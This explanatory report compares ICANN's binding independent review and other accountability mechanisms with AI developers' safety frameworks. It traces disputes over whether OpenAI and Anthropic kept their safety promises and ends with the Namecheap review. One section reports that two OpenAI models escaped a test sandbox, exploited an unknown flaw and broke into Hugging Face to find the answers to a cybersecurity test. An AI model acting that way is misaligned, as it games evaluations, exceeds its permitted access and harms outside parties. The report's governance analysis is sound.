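# ICANN's accountability mechanisms as a model for holding AI developers to safety commitments

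## What is ICANN, and why compare it with AI developers?

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, or ICANN, is a private nonprofit corporation in California. It coordinates the domain name system, the worldwide directory that turns names such as wikipedia.org into the numerical addresses computers use to find one another. It is fairly small, with 447 staff in December 2025 according to its *CEO Report to the Board* (2025). ICANN worked under a contract with the US government from 1998 until 2016. Since 1 October 2016 no government has supervised it in that way, and people who think it has broken its own rules turn first to procedures in its bylaws.

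Like ICANN, the companies that build the most capable AI systems are private, make decisions that affect people all over the world, and have published promises about safety. In early 2026 a handful of people who know ICANN well began arguing in public about whether its experience could help with AI. Their answers were mostly discouraging, but for different reasons.

### One root

A computer looks up a domain name from right to left, starting with the last part, called the top-level domain. To find wikipedia.org, it queries a root server to find which machines keep the records for .org, then queries one of those machines about wikipedia.org and receives an address. Every root server uses the same file, the root zone, which lists all the top-level domains and the machines that keep their records.

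ICANN decides what goes into that file. For each generic top-level domain, such as .org or .web, it chooses an operator, signs a contract with it and sets policies for registering names under the domain. (Country-code domains such as .uk follow separate rules.) ICANN also allocates blocks of internet addresses to the regional bodies that distribute them, and keeps registries of the technical values that internet protocols need.

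Anybody can run a top-level domain outside ICANN's root, and people have, but hardly anyone visits because visitors must first change the settings on their own computers. Chris McElroy, who took part in such alternative roots, complains that ICANN sold names that others had already created on rival roots, including .biz, and that an application cost about $180,000. McElroy, who admits to some bias, was commenting on *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, an article on the internet-infrastructure trade website CircleID. The grievance makes sense only because a place in ICANN's root is worth so much more than a place anywhere else.

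ICANN still makes decisions of this sort. It prepared a new round of top-level domains for 2026, and it reported on its blog that its applicant support programme had received 75 applications from 27 countries and territories by 19 December 2025.

### From contract to self-government

The US government never intended to run the naming system permanently. In a policy statement of 10 June 1998, the Commerce Department committed to moving it to private management, and a new corporation, ICANN, applied to take over that autumn. On 10 November, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 1998) announced that it was reviewing the application. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (1998) took effect on 21 November.

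Critics complained early on that ICANN's board did not keep the public informed and that its leadership did not reflect the internet's global reach. ICANN, a private body, responded by rewriting its bylaws. It would become a membership organisation, with directors elected from four pools of members, according to the news report *ICANN Passes New Bylaws to Answer Critics*. By 2015 this written commitment to accountability was gone from the bylaws, which made no provision for members, and the board objected when reformers tried to create a membership.

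Government supervision consisted largely of paperwork. In 2014, NTIA described its role as the procedural one of administering changes to the root zone file, through a contract with ICANN and a separate agreement with Verisign, which handled related root zone tasks. But the ICANN contract had an end date, which gave ICANN a reason to keep NTIA satisfied.

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to give up the role. It asked ICANN to coordinate the development of a plan with broad support from the "multistakeholder" community, meaning the businesses, engineers, civil society groups, governments and users who make internet policy together. The plan had to strengthen that way of working, keep the naming system secure and stable, meet the needs of its customers and keep the internet open. NTIA also said it would not accept a plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental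 body, so the replacement had to come from within ICANN and its community.

CCWG-Accountability, the working group that negotiated the reforms, described the US contract as an "accountability backstop" in its *Supplemental Final Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* (2016) and concluded that ICANN needed new checks once the contract was gone. The group also called NTIA a "perceived" enforcement body, a much weaker description that is probably more accurate. A parallel group planning the handover of the naming functions made its proposal expressly conditional on the accountability reforms, so the community's support for the transition depended on getting new powers over the board.

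The accountability terms took three drafts and most of 2015 to negotiate, according to ICANNWiki's *CCWG-Accountability Work Stream 1*. In May the working group proposed making ICANN's constituencies legal members of the corporation. The board worried that so radical a change could have unintended consequences, and the group dropped the idea in June. In August it proposed a single member acting for all the constituencies. The board objected again and submitted an analysis by the law firm Jones Day. Under California law, a sole member could amend the bylaws without the board's approval, sue the corporation and dismiss directors without cause. Jones Day thought it unclear whether ICANN could enforce bylaws that limited those rights.

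The third draft, in November, settled on a "sole designator", a body whose only statutory power is to appoint and remove directors. The community's other new powers rest on the bylaws, so the group protected them by placing them among the "fundamental" bylaws, which the board cannot change without the community's approval. The community got less than it had first asked for, but it gained a safeguard against the kind of quiet rewriting that had removed the membership promise.

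On 9 June 2016 NTIA (2016) found that the plan met its conditions and listed the community's enforceable powers against the board among the plan's key provisions. Four US states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October. In *Stewardship of IANA Functions Transitions to Global Internet Community*, Jett (2016) announced for ICANN that internet users would notice no difference. In *ICANN's Accountability & Transparency*, Keith Drazek of Verisign calls the reforms the most significant changes to ICANN's governance structure in more than two decades. ICANN was still a California corporation, subject to US law and courts.

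### Three ways to challenge ICANN

Two of the mechanisms that now hold ICANN accountable in place of the old contract, independent review and reconsideration, are older than the transition. ICANNWiki traces both to a 2002 reform. The 2016 negotiators strengthened them and added the Empowered Community.

Independent review is an arbitration. Anyone directly harmed by an alleged breach has standing to bring a case. A panel of three decides whether ICANN violated its articles of incorporation or bylaws through something it did or failed to do, and issues a written ruling called the final declaration. In its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), ICANN agrees to treat these rulings as binding, and a claimant can ask a court to enforce one if the board rejects it.

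A person or organisation harmed by something ICANN's board or staff did or failed to do can file a reconsideration request with the board. The request must argue that the conduct contradicted ICANN's mission, commitments or policies, or that the decision-makers overlooked material information or relied on false information. It must normally be filed within 30 days. An ombudsman usually evaluates it first, a board committee then makes a recommendation, and the full board decides, in principle within 135 days of filing.

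The Empowered Community is the sole designator created by the 2015 negotiations. It is an unincorporated association under California law and acts on the instructions of five constituencies, the decisional participants, which represent generic domains, country-code domains, internet addresses, governments and ordinary users. Through the association, they can reject budgets, plans and ordinary bylaw changes, remove a single director or the entire board, and start their own independent review. Changes to the fundamental bylaws need their consent. In July 2026, for example, the addressing constituency backed amendments that the board had approved in May, according to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews*.

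### What the two have in common

ICANN has no regulatory power from any government, as its bylaws state explicitly. It enforces its policies through contracts with the companies that run and sell domain names, but its decisions affect people in every country. An AI developer is in a similar position when it decides which model to release and with what safeguards. It has no public authority either, and its decision affects people who have no contract with it.

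States have also been slow to take charge of AI. Chesterman (2025) argues in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on AI and international law, that AI is shifting economic and increasingly political power from governments to companies. The essay's evidence includes Stanford's AI Index, which found that industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models it tracked in 2022. Chesterman adds that states outside the European Union have hesitated to write new laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. This resembles ICANN's situation only loosely, because the US government gave up its oversight of ICANN deliberately, after two years of conditions and review, whereas most governments have not yet taken charge of AI.

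The third similarity, and the most important for accountability, is that ICANN and leading AI developers have both put commitments in writing. ICANN has committed, for example, to apply its documented policies "consistently, neutrally, objectively, and fairly". Several AI developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which AI capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. An outside judge could use such a framework to assess a developer's conduct, at least in principle. ICANN went further by giving outsiders a procedure for holding it to its commitments, in which an independent review panel can test its conduct against the written text.

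### Where the comparison strains

ICANN manages the root of the domain name system, and there can be only one root. Mark Datysgeld, replying to McElroy's CircleID article, described it as a technical chokepoint that everyone needs if names are to work everywhere. Large language models have no equivalent. People can copy the weights of an openly released model (the numbers that make up the trained system), retrain it and run it on their own machines, whatever the original developer has decided. Datysgeld granted that AI may have other chokepoints, such as the supply of computing power or the big distribution platforms, but doubted that they would ever be as binding.

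This difference has at least two consequences for accountability. First, a company that wants a top-level domain cannot go elsewhere when ICANN refuses, so it has a strong reason to pay for a formal challenge, whereas an unhappy customer of an AI developer can switch to another. (A bystander harmed by the model cannot, which is one reason the analogy still partly holds.) Second, ICANN loses no customers to a rival root by submitting to arbitration, but a developer that accepts a binding check may fall behind a competitor that does not, and the check does not cover the competitor's model.

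ICANN also has a narrower job than an AI developer. Its bylaws bar it from acting outside its mission and, apart from a few matters tied to naming, from regulating the content that travels over the internet. A developer's decisions about a general-purpose model have no comparable boundary. The same model may write software for one person and give medical information to another, so a safety commitment has to cover uses that nobody listed when the developer wrote it.

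ICANN and AI developers are also funded differently. ICANN collects recurring fees linked to domain names from the registries and registrars it contracts with. These fees give it a steady income without shareholders, and its community can afford to hold meetings and argue. They may also give the industry that pays them considerable influence; McElroy speaks of "corporate capture". However, ICANN's bylaws bar it from competing with the registries and registrars that its policies affect. AI developers raise money from investors who expect a return, and they compete with the firms that would have to join any common scheme.

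Finally, ICANN conducts much of its business in public. It must normally publish board resolutions within two business days of a meeting, and it posts the filings in independent reviews on its website, with exceptions for material such as trade secrets. For an AI developer, these exceptions would cover much of what an outsider needs to see. Evidence about whether a company kept a safety promise may consist of internal test results, details of security measures or the behaviour of an unreleased model. An accountability procedure can work around some secrecy, but one for AI would probably have to treat secrecy as the default and specify what must be disclosed, whereas ICANN's designers could start from openness and specify exceptions.

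### The Mok and Bekele exchange

McElroy's article, from February 2026, was a list of questions for other internet-governance veterans. One of them began from the premise that ICANN's accountability mechanisms had been "mostly performative" and asked what binding mechanisms could hold AI developers responsible instead. Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford University and a trustee of the Internet Society, answered in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*

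In his reply, Mok rejects the analogy, though he rather likes ICANN. He thinks internet governance worked because several favourable conditions coincided: a government wanted to hand over control, engineers had the standing to build institutions, and unique resources brought in a steady income. People then wanted "one world, one Internet", but he points out that hardly anyone today wants one world with one AI. Users want choice, and many governments see having their own AI as a way to protect their autonomy. He does not accept that ICANN's accountability was merely performative, and he asks whether governments and their militaries might deserve more attention than corporate developers.

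Mok would keep the underlying principle of making decisions from the bottom up and sharing power beyond large companies and governments. He writes that AI governance does neither and will need to find its own way to do both.

Sophia Bekele objected in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* ("IRP" is ICANN's abbreviation for its independent review process). She is not a neutral observer, because she founded DotConnectAfrica, which applied to run .africa and won an independent review against ICANN, and she calls the dispute "my case". She argues that the record of such reviews shows a system unable to give even winning claimants a meaningful remedy, meaning a change in their actual position. She names five disputes, but by her own account only three were victories that changed little. Another ended after political intervention, and the fifth was dismissed because the claimant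 company no longer existed. These cases are thin support for a claim about the whole system, but the claim is specific and the cases are public, so readers can check it. Three such victories would be a serious matter in a process that has had a few dozen users at most.

Part of the quarrel was a misunderstanding. Bekele thought Mok was proposing ICANN as a model for AI. Mok replied on 7 March that he had argued the opposite, and that his point about civil society was only that ICANN had included it from the beginning, however imperfectly, while AI governance had not. Bekele answered on 12 March by citing a July 2024 post in which Mok had called ICANN "another potential model". By then the two agreed on the main conclusion, since neither wanted a copy of ICANN for AI.

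Mok and Bekele reach that conclusion for different reasons, however. Mok's objections concern the governance of AI as a whole: who should set the rules, for which systems, and in which countries. Holding a single company to its promises is a smaller problem, so one could think ICANN useless as a blueprint for a world AI authority and still want to use its arbitration clause in one developer's safety framework. Bekele's objection applies to a single company too. If a claimant can prove that ICANN broke its bylaws and still get nothing, a developer could adopt the same procedure, lose a case and carry on much as before. Her demands for any new institution include a forum that can examine conduct throughout an organisation, not only the decisions of its board.

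### A success, but at what?

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, takes a much more favourable view of ICANN than Bekele does, presenting it as a successful case of polycentric governance, in which several centres of authority share control. Harré draws on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries without privatising them or handing them to the state. Harré finds in ICANN several features that Ostrom identified as typical of durable arrangements: defined constituencies, a say in the rules for those affected by them, regular monitoring, and sanctions that escalate from community pressure to the removal of directors. On this reading, the 2016 transition was a healthy adaptation, because the community built new checks when the old one disappeared. Harré would apply the same principles to institutions for AI.

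However, Harré shows only that ICANN's design includes the features on Ostrom's list. Harré counts a power to remove directors as a sanction even if nobody has ever used it, and counts a review process even if winning a review doesn't help the winner. Bekele's complaint is about the difference between ICANN's rules and their results, so the two accounts can both be true.

Chesterman is replying to Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind whose book *AI Needs You* offers early internet governance as a hopeful precedent. He grants that ICANN may well embody open deliberation, but writes that it does so for "an exceptionally narrow and easily defined category of disputes" over unique identifiers. An ICANN dispute often starts from a concrete decision, such as a refusal to let an applicant run a particular domain, which can be checked against a published policy. Some safety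 commitments could be nearly as easy to judge, such as a promise to publish a test report before releasing a model. But a panel of three arbitrators would struggle to say when a company had broken a promise to keep risk acceptably low.

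## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept their promises?

AI developers made their first joint safety promises to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies signed up over the following year. They promised, among other things, to test models before release with some outside help, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do, but the commitments included no procedure for complaints.

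In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a partly different group of sixteen companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, that set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Several of the companies missed the deadline for publishing a framework.

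*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) broke the eight commitments from 2023 into 30 indicators and scored each company on what it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, the average was a little over half, and most companies scored zero on protecting model weights. But these scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, so a company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would score no better than one that left them exposed. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They could establish only whether a company had shown that it kept a promise, and outsiders often can't establish more than that.

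### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI followed in December. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a first-person account by someone who developed the idea with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. If a company's policy forbids training a more capable model until certain protections exist, the company has a strong reason to build them quickly.

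The rules therefore mostly take an if-then form. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the easiest to follow, covers three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets High and Critical thresholds for each. A model is High in biology, for instance, if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then tighten security and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. If a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough for that level.

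OpenAI assesses a model with automated tests before release and can follow them with deeper studies, such as laboratory trials. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The company brings in third-party testers at its discretion, if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available.

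Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, sets four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and the fourth covers AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are generally more ambitious, and Anthropic explicitly declines to promise that it will follow them if other developers do not.

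Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports instead of fixing its tests in advance. The reports must describe the evidence about each model, the safeguards in place and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors.

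The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. The company calls its thresholds critical capability levels and reviews a written safety argument before releasing a model that reaches one. It warns that its adoption of these protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

All the developers can rewrite their own frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a log of what changed. These requirements do constrain Anthropic, but they are weaker than ICANN's, because ICANN's board cannot amend a fundamental bylaw without the Empowered Community's consent.

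### Firm and discretionary promises

Whether anyone can check that a developer has kept a promise depends on how the promise is worded. Anthropic's policy includes the sentence "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." If seven months pass without a report, Anthropic has broken this promise, whatever its reasons.

The second promise is that if Anthropic's models looked dangerous in circumstances that its specific commitments do not cover, the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". If Anthropic released such a model the next day, it could reply that it had strongly considered a pause and decided against it. Even an arbitrator who had read every internal email would have trouble finding a breach, because Anthropic promised only to consider a pause.

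Many promises are firmly worded but apply only if the developer decides that a condition has been met. Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. An outsider could easily tell if no review had taken place, but the review is due only if Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed its threshold for automated research, and if its officers, board or trust judge the redactions significant. OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical has the same weakness, because OpenAI decides when a model is Critical.

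Anthropic also tasks the Responsible Scaling Officer with making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the same person is responsible for carrying out the policy and deciding what it means. ICANN's bylaws instead give the power of interpretation to an outside panel when someone brings an independent review.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out.

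The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping the safeguard against misalignment that the High rating required. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its testers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and maintained that it needed the safeguard only when high cyber capability was combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

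OpenAI's table of thresholds has one column for risks and another for the safeguards they require. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column lists protection against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The words about autonomy are in the risks column. OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework, which requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model combines long-range autonomy with a High capability. On balance, the Midas Project has the better argument, since a reader would expect any conditions on a safeguard to be in the safeguards column.

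Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, it still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that autonomy. A panel could reasonably have asked why OpenAI treated uncertainty about the model's cyber capability as a reason for caution, but did not extend the same caution to autonomy.

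A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the state could potentially rule on the dispute. However, the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was perfectly clear and criticised OpenAI for calling it ambiguous after the release instead of updating the plan beforehand.

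### OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The models were searching for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought that the breach appeared to meet this definition. Johnston conceded that the flaws might not have been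 severe enough, but that doubt affects only the first criterion. To apply the second, a panel would need internal evidence of whether the attack was novel, whether Hugging Face counted as hardened, and how general the models' instructions were.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models were Critical. It replied that it was reviewing the incident with external advisers under the oversight of a board committee.

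Over the next six weeks OpenAI published three statements that bear on the promise:

- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach. It paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls and let the rest continue.
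- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the large run on 28 August.

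OpenAI slowed down and says the delays were expensive, but it continued some work on Astra throughout August. Whether it kept its promise depends partly on when Astra is considered to have been rated Critical. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced the Critical rating and the adequacy of the safeguards in the same post. By its own account, then, it never lacked adequate safeguards while Astra was rated Critical. An outside judge might have dated the rating differently, perhaps to 7 August, and would then have had to ask which safeguards OpenAI had specified by that day.

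OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had rated Critical, which implies that it had not given that rating to the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach. None of the three posts explains why.

OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress, and two weeks later OpenAI applied the existing threshold to Astra. OpenAI hardly broke a promise by missing this expectation, because it had never committed to updating the framework first.

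### How the promises change

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. The newest company-by-company assessment is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

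Anthropic still came first among the nine companies graded in the 2026 AI Safety Index, with a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives its score as 2.66, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, which both received a C. Meta came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades cover governance, transparency, risk assessment and other matters, so a low grade does not mean that reviewers found a broken promise.

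Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to trace because it keeps old versions online and logs the changes. The table lists the main revisions related to accountability. The last column is a judgment about each revision's effect.

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allows up to six months between full rounds of testing, instead of three | Weaker |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development | Stronger |
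| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops the commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Weaker |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard must stop | Weaker |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaces the general promise to hold back unsafe models with narrower commitments | Conditional on rivals |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Introduces Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals | Stronger |
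| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Guarantees unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Weaker |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public report | Stronger |

The first change followed a breach. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes a review of its first year under the policy, which found a small number of lapses. In one, it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It considered the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. That may well be right, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting a lapse that outsiders were unlikely to notice. But the company itself found the breach, judged its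 seriousness and changed the rule.

The February 2026 rewrite changed much more. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company to neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate protections, and this applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

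Anthropic's new commitments depend on what its rivals do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it has promised to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it has promised to match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. If a competitor only adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic has promised a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

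This leaves out the case in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic considers that case likely enough to prepare for, but has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause if it arises.

OpenAI has a narrower clause about rivals. It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The duty to announce is firm, and outsiders who learned that OpenAI had lowered a safeguard could fairly easily check whether it had announced the change.

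GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, is partly sympathetic to the rewrite in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than maintain commitments it would not follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it notes that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. The old promise was easier for an outsider to judge than the new one, and probably less likely to survive serious competition. If Anthropic had bound itself to an outside tribunal in 2023, it might have had to choose between obeying a ruling and keeping up with its rivals.

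### Who can obtain a ruling?

Anthropic has one procedure that comes fairly close to a ruling. About once a year, it commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer might well catch a late Risk Report. But the review does not cover substantive outcomes, the policy does not require Anthropic to publish it, and outsiders have no right to submit a complaint. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI can report suspected violations, but each company investigates the reports itself.

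*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls decisions about frontier AI, reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI committed their companies to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Such access would help with the kind of factual question that the Midas Project could not settle from public documents, but it would not give anyone the power to decide the answer. At most laboratories, according to the paper, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

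The Midas Project and OpenAI could publish conflicting readings of OpenAI's framework. California's attorney general may take up such a case but does not have to. An applicant for a top-level domain that believes ICANN has broken its bylaws can file for independent review and get a final declaration on whether it did. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework gives anyone outside the company that right.

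## How does ICANN's binding independent review work, and who can use it?

In February 2020 Namecheap, a company that sells domain names to the public, began an independent review against ICANN over wholesale prices. Until mid-2019, ICANN's contracts with the operators of .org, .info and .biz, which supply Namecheap, had limited increases in those prices to 10% a year. ICANN renewed the contracts without the limit, although almost all of the more than 4,000 public comments it had received objected. Many of the comments came from an online template. Namecheap argued that the decision broke ICANN's articles and bylaws.

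Namecheap won in December 2022, after its case had gone through almost every stage of the procedure. The panel's ruling, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (2022), gives a dated account of each one.

### From complaint to ruling

Before a claimant files, the two sides can hold voluntary talks, known as the cooperative engagement process. If the claimant doesn't take part in good faith and ICANN later wins, the panel must make the claimant pay all of ICANN's reasonable costs, including legal fees. In a draft of the procedural rules, ICANN (2016) described the talks as confidential and barred both sides from using them as evidence later. Namecheap and ICANN met for such talks in November 2019 but did not reach an agreement.

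The claimant then files with the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, a branch of the American Arbitration Association that administers the cases. The Centre's *Interim Supplementary Procedures for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN)* (2018) sets the deadlines for filing, which are 120 days after the claimant learns how ICANN's conduct affects it and no later than 12 months after the conduct. The opening argument can fill only 25 double-spaced pages, not counting evidence.

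Namecheap lost part of its case on timing. It had first asked ICANN's board to reconsider the price decision, but that request mentioned only .org and .info. When Namecheap added .biz to the independent review, ICANN objected that the claim was too late, and the panel agreed.

Each side chooses one panelist, and those two choose the third. All three are supposed to come from a standing panel, a permanent pool of specialists, but in 2020 ICANN had not yet set one up, so the parties had to find panelists elsewhere. Namecheap and ICANN chose theirs in April, and the chair's appointment became official on 14 July, nearly five months after Namecheap filed its case.

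A claimant who can't wait that long may ask for interim relief, typically a freeze on ICANN's decision. A single emergency panelist hears the request, and the claimant must establish all of the following:

- it faces a harm that no later remedy could adequately repair;
- it is likely to win, or at least raises sufficiently serious questions;
- the balance of hardships tips decidedly in its favour.

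Namecheap asked for interim relief on the day it filed. It wanted ICANN to keep the price limit on .org and to stop work on a proposed sale of .org's operator to a for-profit company. The emergency panelist refused 24 days later, finding that the balance of hardships favoured ICANN. The sale later fell through anyway. In a dispute over .hotel, an emergency panelist kept the rival applications for that domain on hold while the case continued but refused the claimants' other requests, according to ICANN's *2021 Annual Report on Accountability Mechanisms* (2021).

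The main panel can order either side to hand over documents that are likely to be relevant and material. It can't order them to disclose legally privileged information or to reveal competition-sensitive information to a competitor. The rules forbid depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before the hearing. If the subject is technical, the panel can consult independent experts at ICANN's expense.

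Disclosure took up much of the time in Namecheap's case. The panel issued 19 procedural orders, several about documents that Namecheap wanted and ICANN had not produced. The panel privately read a draft report by ICANN's economist because the parties disagreed about whether it was privileged. It also refused to summon certain ICANN witnesses.

Hearings normally take place by video or telephone and consist only of argument, unless the panel decides that it needs witnesses. The Namecheap hearing lasted five days in the spring of 2022, with closing arguments in June. The panel issued its final declaration, which is more than 160 pages long, on 23 December. Namecheap's main brief had more than 400 numbered paragraphs, so the 25-page limit on opening arguments is a poor guide to how much written material a case can involve.

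A panel decides by majority and must state who won each part of the claim. The losing side has 60 days to appeal to the full standing panel, which checks whether the first panel made a clear error of judgment or applied the wrong legal standard.

### Who counts as harmed?

Under ICANN's bylaws, a claimant must have been "materially affected" by the dispute, which means suffering an injury "directly and causally connected" to the alleged breach. Individuals, companies and informal groups can all qualify. The Empowered Community does not have to meet the test, because the bylaws treat it as affected by everything ICANN does.

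ICANN argued that Namecheap had no standing. It read "has been" affected to mean that the harm must already have happened, and none of the three operators had raised prices by more than 10% in a year since the limit ended. ICANN added that even if one did, Namecheap would pass the increase on to its customers and lose nothing.

The panel disagreed, mainly because it accepted that harm to a claimant's procedural rights can be enough. Suppose ICANN must consult openly before a decision and fails to. Nobody can prove that a proper consultation would have changed the result, so requiring such proof would put most procedural breaches beyond review. To avoid letting in everyone who disliked a decision, the panel required the claimant to have a concrete interest that the procedure is meant to protect.

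The panel borrowed this test from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, a 1992 US Supreme Court decision. In that decision's example, a person who lives next to the site of a proposed dam can challenge the licensing agency for failing to study the environmental effects, even if the study might not stop the dam and construction will take years, but a person who lives far away may not. Namecheap was like the neighbour because it bought names from the operators whose price caps ICANN had just removed.

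The Namecheap panel also relied on an earlier independent review. The Gulf Cooperation Council, an alliance of six Arab states, had opposed an application for .persiangulf, and in 2016 a panel ruled that the Council had standing because ICANN's board had allegedly failed to consider its objections. ICANN's bylaws require panels to take such precedents into account. The Namecheap panel did not learn that the 2016 decision dealt with standing until ICANN's lawyer mentioned this in closing arguments. Before then, it had understood from both sides that no panel had ever ruled on the question.

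Namecheap also had standing because of the current risk of future price rises. ICANN read the rule as counting only an actual price rise as harm. In an earlier order, the panel had pointed out that claims expire after 12 months, so under that reading the operators could have prevented any review by waiting a year to raise prices.

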